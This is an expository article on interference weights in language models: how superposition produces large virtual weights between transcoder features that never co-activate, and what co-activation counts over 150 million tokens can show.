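# Interference weights between language model features that are never active together

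## Features, transcoders and the fixed weights between them

An interference weight is a connection in a neural network that does not help the network's output and may make it worse. It arises because the network stores more concepts than it has room to keep apart. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Most of this work concerns language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest that these connections may be the main obstacle to explaining how such a model works in general, rather than what it does on one example.

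### The residual stream

A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one token at a time. It multiplies a vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies the results by a second matrix.

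For every token the model keeps a single vector $x$, which starts out as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Each layer adds to it twice:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to one another only through the stream, which does no computation itself. A layer writes by adding a vector to the stream and reads by taking inner products between the stream and the layer's own fixed vectors. An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

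Elhage and colleagues pointed out that, because both operations are linear, multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one gives the direct connection between the two, however many layers lie in between. They named these products virtual weights. Virtual weights are derived from the model's matrices rather than trained or stored separately.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

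### Features and superposition

Neurons turn out to be poor units for explaining a model, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which correspond to directions in the stream and which need not line up with any one neuron. On this picture, if features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are active with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and have directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$, the model represents their joint presence by the vector $a_1W_1 + a_2W_2 + \dots$

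The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not commit firmly to any. For practical purposes, researchers studying interference weights mostly define a feature as a unit of a sparse dictionary, which is a long learned list of directions, only a few of which are in use on any given token.

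A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions that are orthogonal, or at right angles, to one another. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions must use some directions that are not orthogonal, which is called superposition. The overlap between two features is the inner product of their directions, each scaled to length one, and it is zero only when the directions are orthogonal. When the overlap is not zero, activating one feature also produces a reading along the other's direction, as if the other were slightly active.

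A model can benefit from this tradeoff if its features are rare. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones at oblique angles, which caused some interference. Rare features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear step at the output can remove small amounts of interference. The experiment shows that trained networks can do this, but the researchers said it was very unclear how far the details carry over to real language models.

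### Transcoders

Studying connections between features requires a dictionary of features. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns features that reconstruct the model's activations at one point. These features show what the model represents there, but not how one feature produces another. A feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection depends on the input.

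Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by replacing the MLP itself. A transcoder is a much wider layer that takes the same input as the MLP and learns to reproduce its output, under a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero. It computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

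where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $i$ owns one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder or read direction, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder or write direction. The read direction determines how strongly the feature responds to the stream; the transcoder then scales the write direction by that amount and adds it to the output. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has a read direction that lines up best with the embeddings of "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it presumably detects Polish surnames.

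A feature's pre-activation is its total input before the nonlinearity, and the feature is active only if its pre-activation exceeds a threshold. With ReLU, the threshold is zero, though the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ effectively shifts it. Other transcoders use JumpReLU, a variant with a separate learned threshold for each feature. Below the threshold, the activation is exactly zero and the feature adds nothing to the transcoder's output.

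Using transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders seems to lose little, at least at modest scale. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them about as sparse and accurate as sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

A team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, extended the design. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature still reads from the stream at one layer, but it has a separate write direction for the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore draws on features from all layers up to $\ell$:

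$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

with $a^{\ell'}$ the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. This shortens the chains a researcher has to follow. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path of seven steps consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. The price is that the CLT may skip steps which the original model really takes.

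The team's largest CLT for 18L, an 18-layer research model, had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. When these features replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts from which the team had removed the easy cases. The weights described below therefore belong, strictly, to a replacement that imitates the model imperfectly.

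### The virtual weight

Take a source feature $s$ in an ordinary transcoder and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, both on the same token. If $s$ has activation $a_s$ and write direction $d_s$, it adds the vector $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream. The target takes the inner product of the whole stream with its read direction $e_t$. Because the stream is a sum, that inner product splits into one term for each thing anyone has written, and the term due to $s$ is

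$$(a_s d_s)\cdot e_t = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The activation $a_s$ changes from token to token. The factor $d_s \cdot e_t$, called the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$, depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text.

For a CLT the source writes several times before the target reads, and the contributions add up. Ameisen and colleagues accordingly sum the source's decoders over the layers from its own, $\ell_s$, up to the last one before the target's, $\ell_t$:

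$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

In an invented example, the stream has three dimensions, and a target feature in layer 3 promotes words that begin with D. Its read direction is $(1,\ 0.5,\ -1)$ and its threshold is 2. Two source features are in layer 1, one that detects the word "Digital" and one that detects Arabic script.

| Source | Writes at layer 1 | Writes at layer 2 | Sum | Virtual weight to target |
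|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) | 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Arabic script | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0.5) | 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

When the "Digital" feature has an activation of 3, it adds (1.5, 0, 1.5) to the stream at layer 1 and (1.5, 3, 0) at layer 2, for a total of (3, 3, 1.5). The target's input is then 3 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 3, which equals the activation of 3 times the virtual weight of 1.0. This exceeds the threshold of 2, so the target becomes active.

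At its maximum activation of 1, the Arabic-script feature contributes 1.5 to the target's input, which is below the threshold. If nothing else on those tokens raises the input further, the target stays off, and the two features never co-activate, meaning they are never active on the same token. Their virtual weight is still the larger of the two in the table.

In most transformers, the virtual weight is constant only up to a scaling factor that varies with the input, because the model rescales the residual stream before each read. On a given token, this factor multiplies everything a target feature reads by the same amount, so it changes the size of the contributions but not their proportions.

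A more serious limit is that the basic virtual weight $V_{st}$ covers only the direct route along one token's residual stream. Attention can also transform a source's output and carry it to a later token, where a target may read it. The matrices of that transformation are fixed too, but the amount that arrives depends on how strongly the later token attends to the earlier one, which varies with the text. A source may also act on a target through a third feature.

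### One prompt or every prompt

One can draw two kinds of graph with these quantities. One kind, the attribution graph, describes a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens and some error terms for what the CLT failed to reconstruct. To compute the graph, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed at the values they took when the original model ran on the prompt. Every direct influence between features then becomes linear, and each edge is the source's activation times a weight that includes the routes through attention. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, and another runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports. Both paths lead to the answer,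 "basketball".

Such a graph does not show what happens on any other prompt. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a Polish-surname feature switches on some later feature. The experiment does not show whether English surnames would also switch on the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature is ever active without it. More prompts can provide more examples, but a researcher who wants a rule has to know how the features connect in general.

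The nodes of the global weight graph are all the features in the dictionary, and its edges are the virtual weights, which are the same for every input. Given a feature, one could use the graph to list everything that feeds it and everything it feeds without running the model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the goal as reading a network the way one reads a computer program. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) extends the idea to vision models, using CLTs to read the connections between visual concepts directly from the weights.

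When Ameisen and colleagues confined the graph to features that are active on two-digit addition problems, most of its edges made sense. For instance, features that promote an answer ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", as expected in a lookup table for addition. Outside such narrow domains, they found the global connections mostly hard to understand.

Part of the reason is the number of weights. If the 10 million features of the largest 18L dictionary are spread evenly over its 17 layers, about 47 trillion pairs have a source in an earlier layer than the target. That number would be manageable if nearly all the weights were zero, but a virtual weight is zero only when the source's summed write direction is exactly orthogonal to the target's read direction, which almost never happens in a crowded residual stream.

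Almost every pair of features in different layers has a weight, including pairs that are never active together. Some of those weights are large, and nothing in the graph distinguishes them from the connections the model uses.

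## Why nearly orthogonal directions still produce large weights

Two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so for most pairs of unrelated features the virtual weight is too small to matter. But a large dictionary has so many pairs that even very unlikely overlaps occur in large numbers, and the weights they produce appear near the top when a feature's connections are ranked by size.

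### A million directions in 1,024 dimensions

Suppose a dictionary has $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ features in a residual stream of $d = 1{,}024$ dimensions, and every read and write direction is a random unit vector. The virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature is then the dot product of the source's write direction and the target's read direction.

The typical size of an overlap follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squares of a unit vector's overlaps with 1,024 perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction favours none of these axes, so the average squared overlap with any one of them is $1/d$. Overlaps are as often positive as negative, so they average zero, with a standard deviation of

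$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{32} \approx 0.031$$

Their distribution is very close to a bell curve, which gives the number of sources that reach a given overlap with one target by chance alone:

| Overlap beyond (positive or negative) | Standard deviations | Expected number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 1 | 317,000 |
| 0.063 | 2 | 45,500 |
| 0.094 | 3 | 2,700 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 60 |
| 0.156 | 5 | 0.5 |

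The largest chance overlap for a single target is typically near 0.15.

Suppose the target also has ten intended inputs, meaning sources whose connection to it is useful, with weights between 0.125 and 0.15. A researcher who lists every weight with magnitude above 0.125 gets about 70 entries, 60 of them accidental. Keeping only the positive weights still leaves about 30 accidental entries alongside the ten intended ones, and size does not distinguish the two groups. Accidental overlap also changes the intended weights. For example, an overlap of −0.03 would lower an intended weight from 0.13 to 0.10, ranking that input below more than a thousand meaningless ones.

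Stronger connections would stand out, because only about one target in 6,000 would have an accidental weight beyond 0.2. But if a target's intended sources are orthogonal to one another, the squares of their weights can add up to at most 1, so ten equal inputs can have weights of at most 0.32 each, and a hundred at most 0.10. Features that combine weak evidence from many sources are therefore the hardest to read from a ranked list.

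The network can tolerate these accidental weights because so few features are active at a time. If 100 of the million features are active on each token, all equally often, then at least one of the 60 large accidental sources is active on only about one token in 170. The ranked list doesn't reflect how often a source is active, so one that is almost never active counts as much as one that is active all the time.

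### A floor under the total

Random directions sound like a poor design that training ought to improve on. As far as the total amount of overlap goes, it hardly can. For any $N$ unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$ in $d$ dimensions, with $N > d$,

$$\sum_{i,j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N^2}{d}$$

For $N$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself, sum to at least $N^2/d$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory. The overlaps form an $N \times N$ matrix. Each vector has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries add up to $N$, and so do the matrix's eigenvalues (its stretching factors along its principal axes). Because the vectors have $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of the squared overlaps equals the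 sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when $d$ eigenvalues share the total equally, giving $d \times (N/d)^2 = N^2/d$.

Subtracting the $N$ self-overlaps leaves at least $N(N-d)/d$ for the pairs of different features. In the running example this is about 976 million, or 976 per feature. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the average one, so at least one pair must satisfy the Welch bound:

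$$\max_{i \ne j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}} \approx 0.0312$$

This is almost the same as the 0.03125 that random directions give on average. The total squared overlap of a million random directions is only about 0.1 percent above the minimum, so training cannot reduce it much, but it can change how the overlap is distributed among pairs.

Four unit vectors in a plane are enough to show this:

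| Angles of the four vectors | Each vector's overlaps with the other three | Sum of squares per vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | −1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | two of size 0.71, one 0 | 1 |

Both arrangements have a total of 4, the minimum for four vectors in two dimensions. In the first, all of the overlap is in two pairs and the other four pairs are orthogonal, while in the second it is spread over four pairs.

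With a million features, removing the overlap within small groups barely increases the overlap elsewhere. Suppose the features fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and features in the same group are often active together. Each group has fewer members than the space's 1,024 dimensions, so its directions can all be orthogonal. The overlap removed from these pairs has to shift to pairs from different groups, but those are about a thousand times as numerous, so their typical overlap stays at 0.031. Overlap within a group is unavoidable only if the group has more than 1,024 members.

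### From features to weights

The bound applies to directions, but the global graph consists of weights. When the features at both ends of a connection are in superposition, the weights between them are forced into superposition too, which Olah and colleagues call weight superposition. A matrix of weights from a million sources to a million targets has $10^{12}$ entries, but all the connections pass through the same 1,024 dimensions. The matrix therefore has a rank of at most 1,024, meaning that every row is a combination of the same 1,024 patterns. A network that needs a few separate connections for each target would generally need many more patterns. It can only approximate the matrix it needs, and the approximation has nonzero weights where there should be zeros.

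In the simplest case, the network only has to copy each feature from one layer to the next. The ideal matrix then has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If each feature's read and write directions are the same, the actual weights are the overlaps, so the bound of $N^2/d$ applies to them directly.

Real transcoder features have separate read and write directions, but this does not necessarily reduce interference relative to a feature's own signal. Shi and colleagues compare the squared error of reading all the features back linearly, assuming that the features vary independently and by equal amounts. The error is at least $N(N-d)/d$ when the read directions must match the write directions, and at least $N-d$ when they can differ. The second bound is lower by a factor of $N/d$, or 977 in the running example. However, if the write directions are spread as evenly as possible, the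 best separate read directions are the write directions scaled down by that same factor. This shrinks each feature's own signal along with the interference, so the ratio between them stays the same. If every feature must be read back at full strength, the minimum of $N^2/d$ applies even when the read and write directions differ.

Weight superposition is also harder to undo than a simple sum would be. Olah and colleagues describe two features that each need to be doubled, with only one dimension to hold them. The network can store them in opposite directions and use a single weight of 2, which implements both connections at full strength. The observed weights therefore need not be the sum of the intended connections, and the researchers suspect that in some cases they are closer to a maximum.

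The lengths of the directions matter too. Doubling a feature's write direction and halving its activations leaves a transcoder's output unchanged, but it doubles every virtual weight leaving that feature. Raw weights are therefore comparable only on a common scale. Suppose that 1 percent of the sources in the running example have write directions three times as long as the rest. For those 10,000 sources, a weight of 0.125 is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero, and about 1,800 of their weights exceed it by chance, compared with 60 from all the other sources. Cross-layer transcoders add further variation because the number of write directions that go into a weight depends on the target's layer.

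The weakest assumption is that the directions are random. If trained directions were confined to 256 of the 1,024 dimensions, the standard deviation would double to 0.063, and about 45,500 sources would pass 0.125. Training can also limit the largest weights. When Olah and colleagues fully trained a toy model on very rare, independent features, they found an upper limit on the interference weights. The figure of 60 is therefore a baseline, and could be far too low or far too high for a trained dictionary.

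### Where overlap costs nothing

Whether training leaves a large overlap in place depends on how much error it causes. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, where a network stores two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, an overlap of −1. Each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other, and is otherwise off. The network reads each feature with a ReLU. When only one is on, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, so both readings are correct. When both are on, they cancel, and the network reads both as off. The expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network instead stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other, the error would be $p$. For features that are on 1 percent of the time, the error is 0.0002 when the network stores both and 0.01 when it stores only one.

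The error disappears if the two features are never active together, even though their directions overlap as strongly as two unit vectors can.

The sign of the overlap matters. If two features have an overlap of +0.5, the presence of one gives the other a false reading of 0.5, which is an error even if the two never occur together. Elhage and colleagues (2022) pointed out that in toy models, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias can also remove the error from small positive interference. So if two features never occur together, training to reduce reconstruction error creates no pressure to shrink a negative overlap of any size, or a positive one small enough for the bias to cancel.

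A few large overlaps between features that are never active together can even help, because they allow smaller overlaps elsewhere. The sum of squared overlaps cannot fall below a minimum, and one pair of exactly opposite directions contributes 1 to that sum, as much as 1,024 pairs with an overlap of 0.031.

Elhage and colleagues found this kind of arrangement when they trained small networks on features that were not independent. In some runs, features came in correlated sets, whose members were either all zero or all nonzero on any given input. In others, the sets were anticorrelated, with at most one member active at a time. Training tended to place correlated features at right angles. When there was too little room, it placed them close together, so that any interference was positive, and under still more pressure it merged them into a single direction. Anticorrelated features tended to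 interfere, most often with negative overlaps.

One of these experiments stored two correlated sets of three features each in three dimensions. Training often produced an octahedron, in which the three directions within each set were perpendicular and each feature pointed exactly opposite one in the other set. All of the overlap was then between the sets, and the total overlap was still at its minimum, 6. In a larger model with two correlated sets, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the model as a whole was in superposition.

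Olah and colleagues tested the same idea on weights in 2025. Their toy model had two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two random features from one of the sets, with strengths between 0 and 1, so features from different sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more widely than the weights within them, and some were very large negative values.

The difference appeared even though features in the same set were rarely active together. A set of 100 has 4,950 pairs, and each input used only one of them. A ranking of this model's weights by absolute size would still probably start with pairs that never occur together, as the argument from reconstruction error predicts.

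The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in a language model. The researchers built the separation between the sets into the data, and features of real text seldom separate so cleanly. For example, a feature for Arabic script and one for an English surname may almost never be active together, except in a bilingual article, where a large negative overlap would do some damage.

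### Overlap that helps

Overlap can also be useful when features tend to occur together, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using features taken from real text. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They then trained networks on about 1.6 million examples to compress and reconstruct these lists of words.

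These networks read each word along the same direction $w_i$ that they use to store it. If $f_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, the reading for the word before the ReLU is

$$\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i$$

The first term is the word's own signal, and the second is interference from all the other words present. If the words were independent, the second term would be noise. But when their co-occurrences follow a small number of patterns, a network can represent a word with a short vector, which produces only a weak signal, and get the rest of the signal from the interference of related words.

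For example, the network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames very poorly when no other words were present, but in real contexts it explained more than half of the variation in whether these words appeared. In 81 percent of the held-out samples that contained "Beatles", interference from the other words improved the reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative bias prevented false readings when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

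The directions for the names of the months formed a circle, and those for seasonal words lay near the months they appear with. "December" therefore raised the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled. Although no two months were orthogonal, a purely linear readout recovered them, explaining 98 percent of their variation. Under the random-direction argument, these overlaps count as interference, but removing them would make the network worse.

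Prieto and colleagues found that networks relied more on patterns of co-occurrence between words when they had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Storing 10,000 words as separate unit vectors requires a total squared length of about 10,000, whereas using the main patterns of co-occurrence in a 1,000-dimensional network requires only about 1,000. Clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions and had faded by 800, but returned at 800 when the penalty was added.

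One 800-dimensional network handled overlap in both ways. A linear readout was enough to recover the 522 most frequent words to a fixed standard, but another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. The study gives no general rule for when each mechanism dominates, and its networks only reconstruct lists of words, using the same direction to read and write each word. It does show that the size of an overlap alone is not enough to tell whether it is useful.

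### Overlap and use

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes into account how features are used. They define the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ as the product of three quantities:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between the two write directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of tokens on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those tokens. A pair with an overlap of 0.1 that is active together on 1 percent of tokens, with an average product of 4, has an effective interference of 0.004. If two features are never active together, their effective interference is zero, even with an overlap of −0.8.

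The study used sparse autoencoders of four designs, trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which about 40 were active on each token. If all features were used equally, a given pair would be active together on about one token in 172,000.

During training, the total squared overlap rose in all four designs, while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. The rise is less surprising than it sounds because training started from random directions. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the total squared overlap is only about 5 percent above its minimum, so it could hardly fall.

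Costa and Tolooshams trace the fall in effective interference to where training exerts pressure. For a simplified autoencoder with no bias and identical read and write directions, they consider a token on which only features $i$ and $j$ are active, with strengths $z_i$ and $z_j$ and write directions $d_i$ and $d_j$. A small training step of size $\eta$ then changes the squared overlap by approximately

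$$-4\eta\,\rho_{ij}^2\,\|z_i d_i - z_j d_j\|^2$$

This is never positive, so a token that activates both features tends to push them towards a right angle. Features that are never active together get no such push. The derivation covers only two active features and a very small step, but the experiments, with about 40 active features and a standard optimiser, showed the same tendency.

The result changed when the researchers allowed each feature to have separate read and write directions. Features that were often active together then tended to have positively overlapping write directions, but each feature's read direction picked up very little from the other's write direction. A virtual weight in the global graph combines one feature's write direction with another's read direction, so two features can have similar write directions without having a large weight between them. The comparison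 is only indirect, because these autoencoders describe a single point in the model, whereas virtual weights connect different layers.

Interactions between features were also substantial. In the autoencoders with separate read and write directions, the positive and negative interactions together amounted to roughly 40 to 50 percent of the average squared length of the reconstruction. A positive value means only that two contributions reinforce each other, and the researchers caution that it does not show whether the interaction helps or harms the model. An overlap can have an effect even when the measured interaction is zero, because the measure is zero for any pair that is never active together, including pairs in which a strong negative overlap keeps one of the features off.

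## How often large weights join features that never co-activate

Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in 18L that makes the model more likely to continue a text with the name of a game. They labelled it "Say a game name" and ranked its virtual weights by absolute value. A second "Say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee were near the top of the list, but many of the other entries were hard to interpret or had no clear connection to games. When the researchers reordered the list to favour pairs that are often active together, many of the unrelated features dropped out, while the second game feature and the frisbee feature stayed.

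One feature picked as an illustration can't show how common the problem is, so they also ran a count.

### A count over 1,000 features

They took 1,000 features that are active on their addition prompts and remain in the pruned attribution graphs, which keep only the most influential nodes and edges. They chose equal numbers from each layer and computed every virtual weight into and out of these features. They called a weight used if the two features it connects were both active on the same token at least once in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data, and unused otherwise.

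If the count used the largest 18L dictionary, which has 10 million features across 17 layers, each sampled feature has a weight to or from every feature in the other 16 layers. That makes about 9.4 million weights per sampled feature and 9.4 billion in all.

Most of the weights were small, and the smallest very often joined features that were never active together. Ameisen and colleagues sorted the weights into bins by size, and in many bins fewer than 10 percent of the pairs had ever been active together. Large negative weights were much less common among pairs that had been active together than among all pairs, perhaps because a strong negative weight keeps the target feature off.

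Even among the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were unused. Only one weight in a million is that large, which here means about 9,400 weights, or an average of nine per sampled feature. This result matters most for reading the global graph because a researcher would look at these weights first.

A direct connection with an unused positive weight had no effect on any of the 150 million tokens in the sample. Whenever the source was active, the target stayed off despite the extra input, and removing the weight would only have lowered that input. Ameisen and colleagues still called the result suggestive rather than conclusive, because their sample may have missed the tokens on which some of these connections matter.

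The choice of features adds to that worry, because features that matter for addition are not a random sample of the dictionary. Their most useful connections may operate mainly on arithmetic, which is presumably a small part of ordinary training text. Two features could interact on "36+59=" and still never be active together in the sample.

Published accounts also differ on which model the count describes. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which shares two of its three authors with the original study, cites the same appendix but attributes the observation to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The appendix lists the model as 18L, and the "Say a game name" example also comes from 18L, so 18L is the safer attribution. The discrepancy may come from the addition case study, which mostly presents results for Haiku.

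### What zero in 150 million tokens can show

Suppose that two features are both active on a given token with probability $q$, and that tokens are independent. The probability of seeing no joint activation in $n$ tokens is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

This falls to 5 percent when $qn$ is about 3. With $n$ equal to 150 million, a count of zero therefore puts a 95 percent upper limit on $q$ of

$$\frac{3}{150{,}000{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

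or 2 in 100 million. At that rate the pair would still be active together about 60 times in the roughly 3 billion tokens on which Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest 18L CLT.

The limit is looser if the tokens are not independent. Features often stay active through a passage, so their joint activations may come in runs. If a pair is active together for 50 tokens at a time, but only in rare documents, finding no joint activations in a sample of whole documents would still allow a rate of up to about three such runs per sample, or 150 tokens. This raises the upper limit to 1 in a million. The researchers shuffled the CLT's training data token by token. If they drew their 150 million tokens from the shuffled data, the sample would include scattered tokens from many more documents, and the problem would mostly disappear.

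The limit also applies to one pair at a time. Of the pairs that are active together at a rate of 2 in 100 million, 5 percent would show a count of zero, as would 37 percent of those with a rate of 1 in 150 million. In a set of 9.4 billion weights, the unused group could contain many pairs that are occasionally active together.

### How often chance alone would bring two features together

A count of zero is surprising only if one would expect more than zero. The simplest comparison is with two features that are active independently, for which the expected count depends on how often each is active. The largest 18L dictionary has an average of 88 active features per token. If that average covers all 17 layers together, an average feature is active on 8.8 tokens in a million. If it refers to each layer separately, the rate is 17 times higher and the expected number of joint activations is almost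 300 times higher.

The evidence suggests that the 88 active features are a total over all layers. Ameisen and colleagues define this number as the average count of active features per input token, and elsewhere they write of about a hundred active features per token position. The size of their graphs also supports this reading. The graph for one short acronym prompt had 55 nodes after default pruning, which typically removes about nine nodes in ten, so it probably had around 550 before. If 88 features were active in every layer, a single token would contribute about 1,500.

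In 150 million tokens, then, an average feature is active about 1,320 times. The chance that an unrelated average feature is active on any one of those tokens is 8.8 in a million, so the expected number of joint activations is

$$150{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\frac{88}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 0.012$$

About 99 percent of such pairs would never be active together in the sample, even without inhibition or interference. If the 88 were a count per layer, the expected number of co-activations would be about 3.4, and only 3 or 4 percent of pairs would never co-activate. The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku would be almost the same as for 18L. Haiku's largest dictionary has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active, so the expected number is about 0.009.

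The result depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues trained 18L dictionaries with as few as 300,000 features and found that the number active per token stayed roughly fixed as the dictionaries grew. An intermediate case is the CLT for GPT-2 small in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which has 589,824 features over 12 layers and an average of 79 active. The table assumes that the 79 is also a total over layers, and that all features in a dictionary are active equally often.

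| Dictionary | Average feature is active on | Expected joint activations in 150 million tokens | Independent pairs with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L, 300,000 features | 1 token in 3,400 | 13 | almost 0% |
| GPT-2 small, 589,824 features | 1 token in 7,500 | 2.7 | 7% |
| 18L, 10 million features | 1 token in 114,000 | 0.012 | 99% |

A count of zero would be strong evidence that something prevents two average features from co-activating in the smallest dictionary, but in the largest it is expected by chance. For zero to be equally informative about an average pair in the largest dictionary, the sample would need enough tokens to expect at least three co-activations by chance. This would take about 39 billion tokens, 13 times as many as the CLT was trained on.

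Real features differ widely in how often they are active. This does not change the average expected number of joint activations across independent pairs, but it concentrates them in pairs of frequent features, so the share of pairs with none would be even higher than 99 percent. Features for subjects that seldom appear in the same text also co-activate less often than chance predicts, which has a similar effect.

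Larger dictionaries also tend to have narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. The features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. If several narrow features have similar read directions, a source that usefully feeds one of them will also have large weights to the others, including some that are never active when the source is. The weights to those features would count as unused, even though they reflect a real relation between two concepts.

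If small weights had nothing to do with when features are active, one would still expect roughly a single-digit percentage of them to be used by chance. For example, a sampled feature that is active on one token in 20,000 is active about six times as often as the average feature. If its partners are average features that are active independently of it, the expected number of joint activations per partner is 0.066, and about 6 percent of its weights would be used.

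The fact that a weight is used proves little, for the same reason. Each of the 9.4 billion weights has an expected count of 0.012, so chance alone would put over 100 million of them in the used group.

The share of the largest positive weights in use is most informative when compared with the share expected by chance. If half were in use, for example, that would be about 40 times the 1.2 percent expected for average independent features. This would suggest that many of the largest weights are real connections, though the other half could still be accidental. Frequent features would need a higher baseline, so a fair comparison would match pairs by how often their features are active.

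A count of zero also limits how often the target can be active when the source is. For an average source, with 1,320 activations in the sample, it means that the target is active on fewer than about 0.23 percent of the source's tokens, with 95 percent confidence. This is good evidence against a connection whose purpose is to switch the target on whenever the source appears. It is weaker evidence against a connection that matters only in special combinations, since 0.23 percent is still about 260 times the chance rate. For a source with only 13 activations, the limit is about 20 percent, so a count of zero is very weak evidence.

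### Strong weights that predict what a feature does

None of this implies that most large weights are accidental. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested whether one can describe a feature from its strongest weights, without searching a dataset for texts that activate it. They used existing transcoders for three small models: GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

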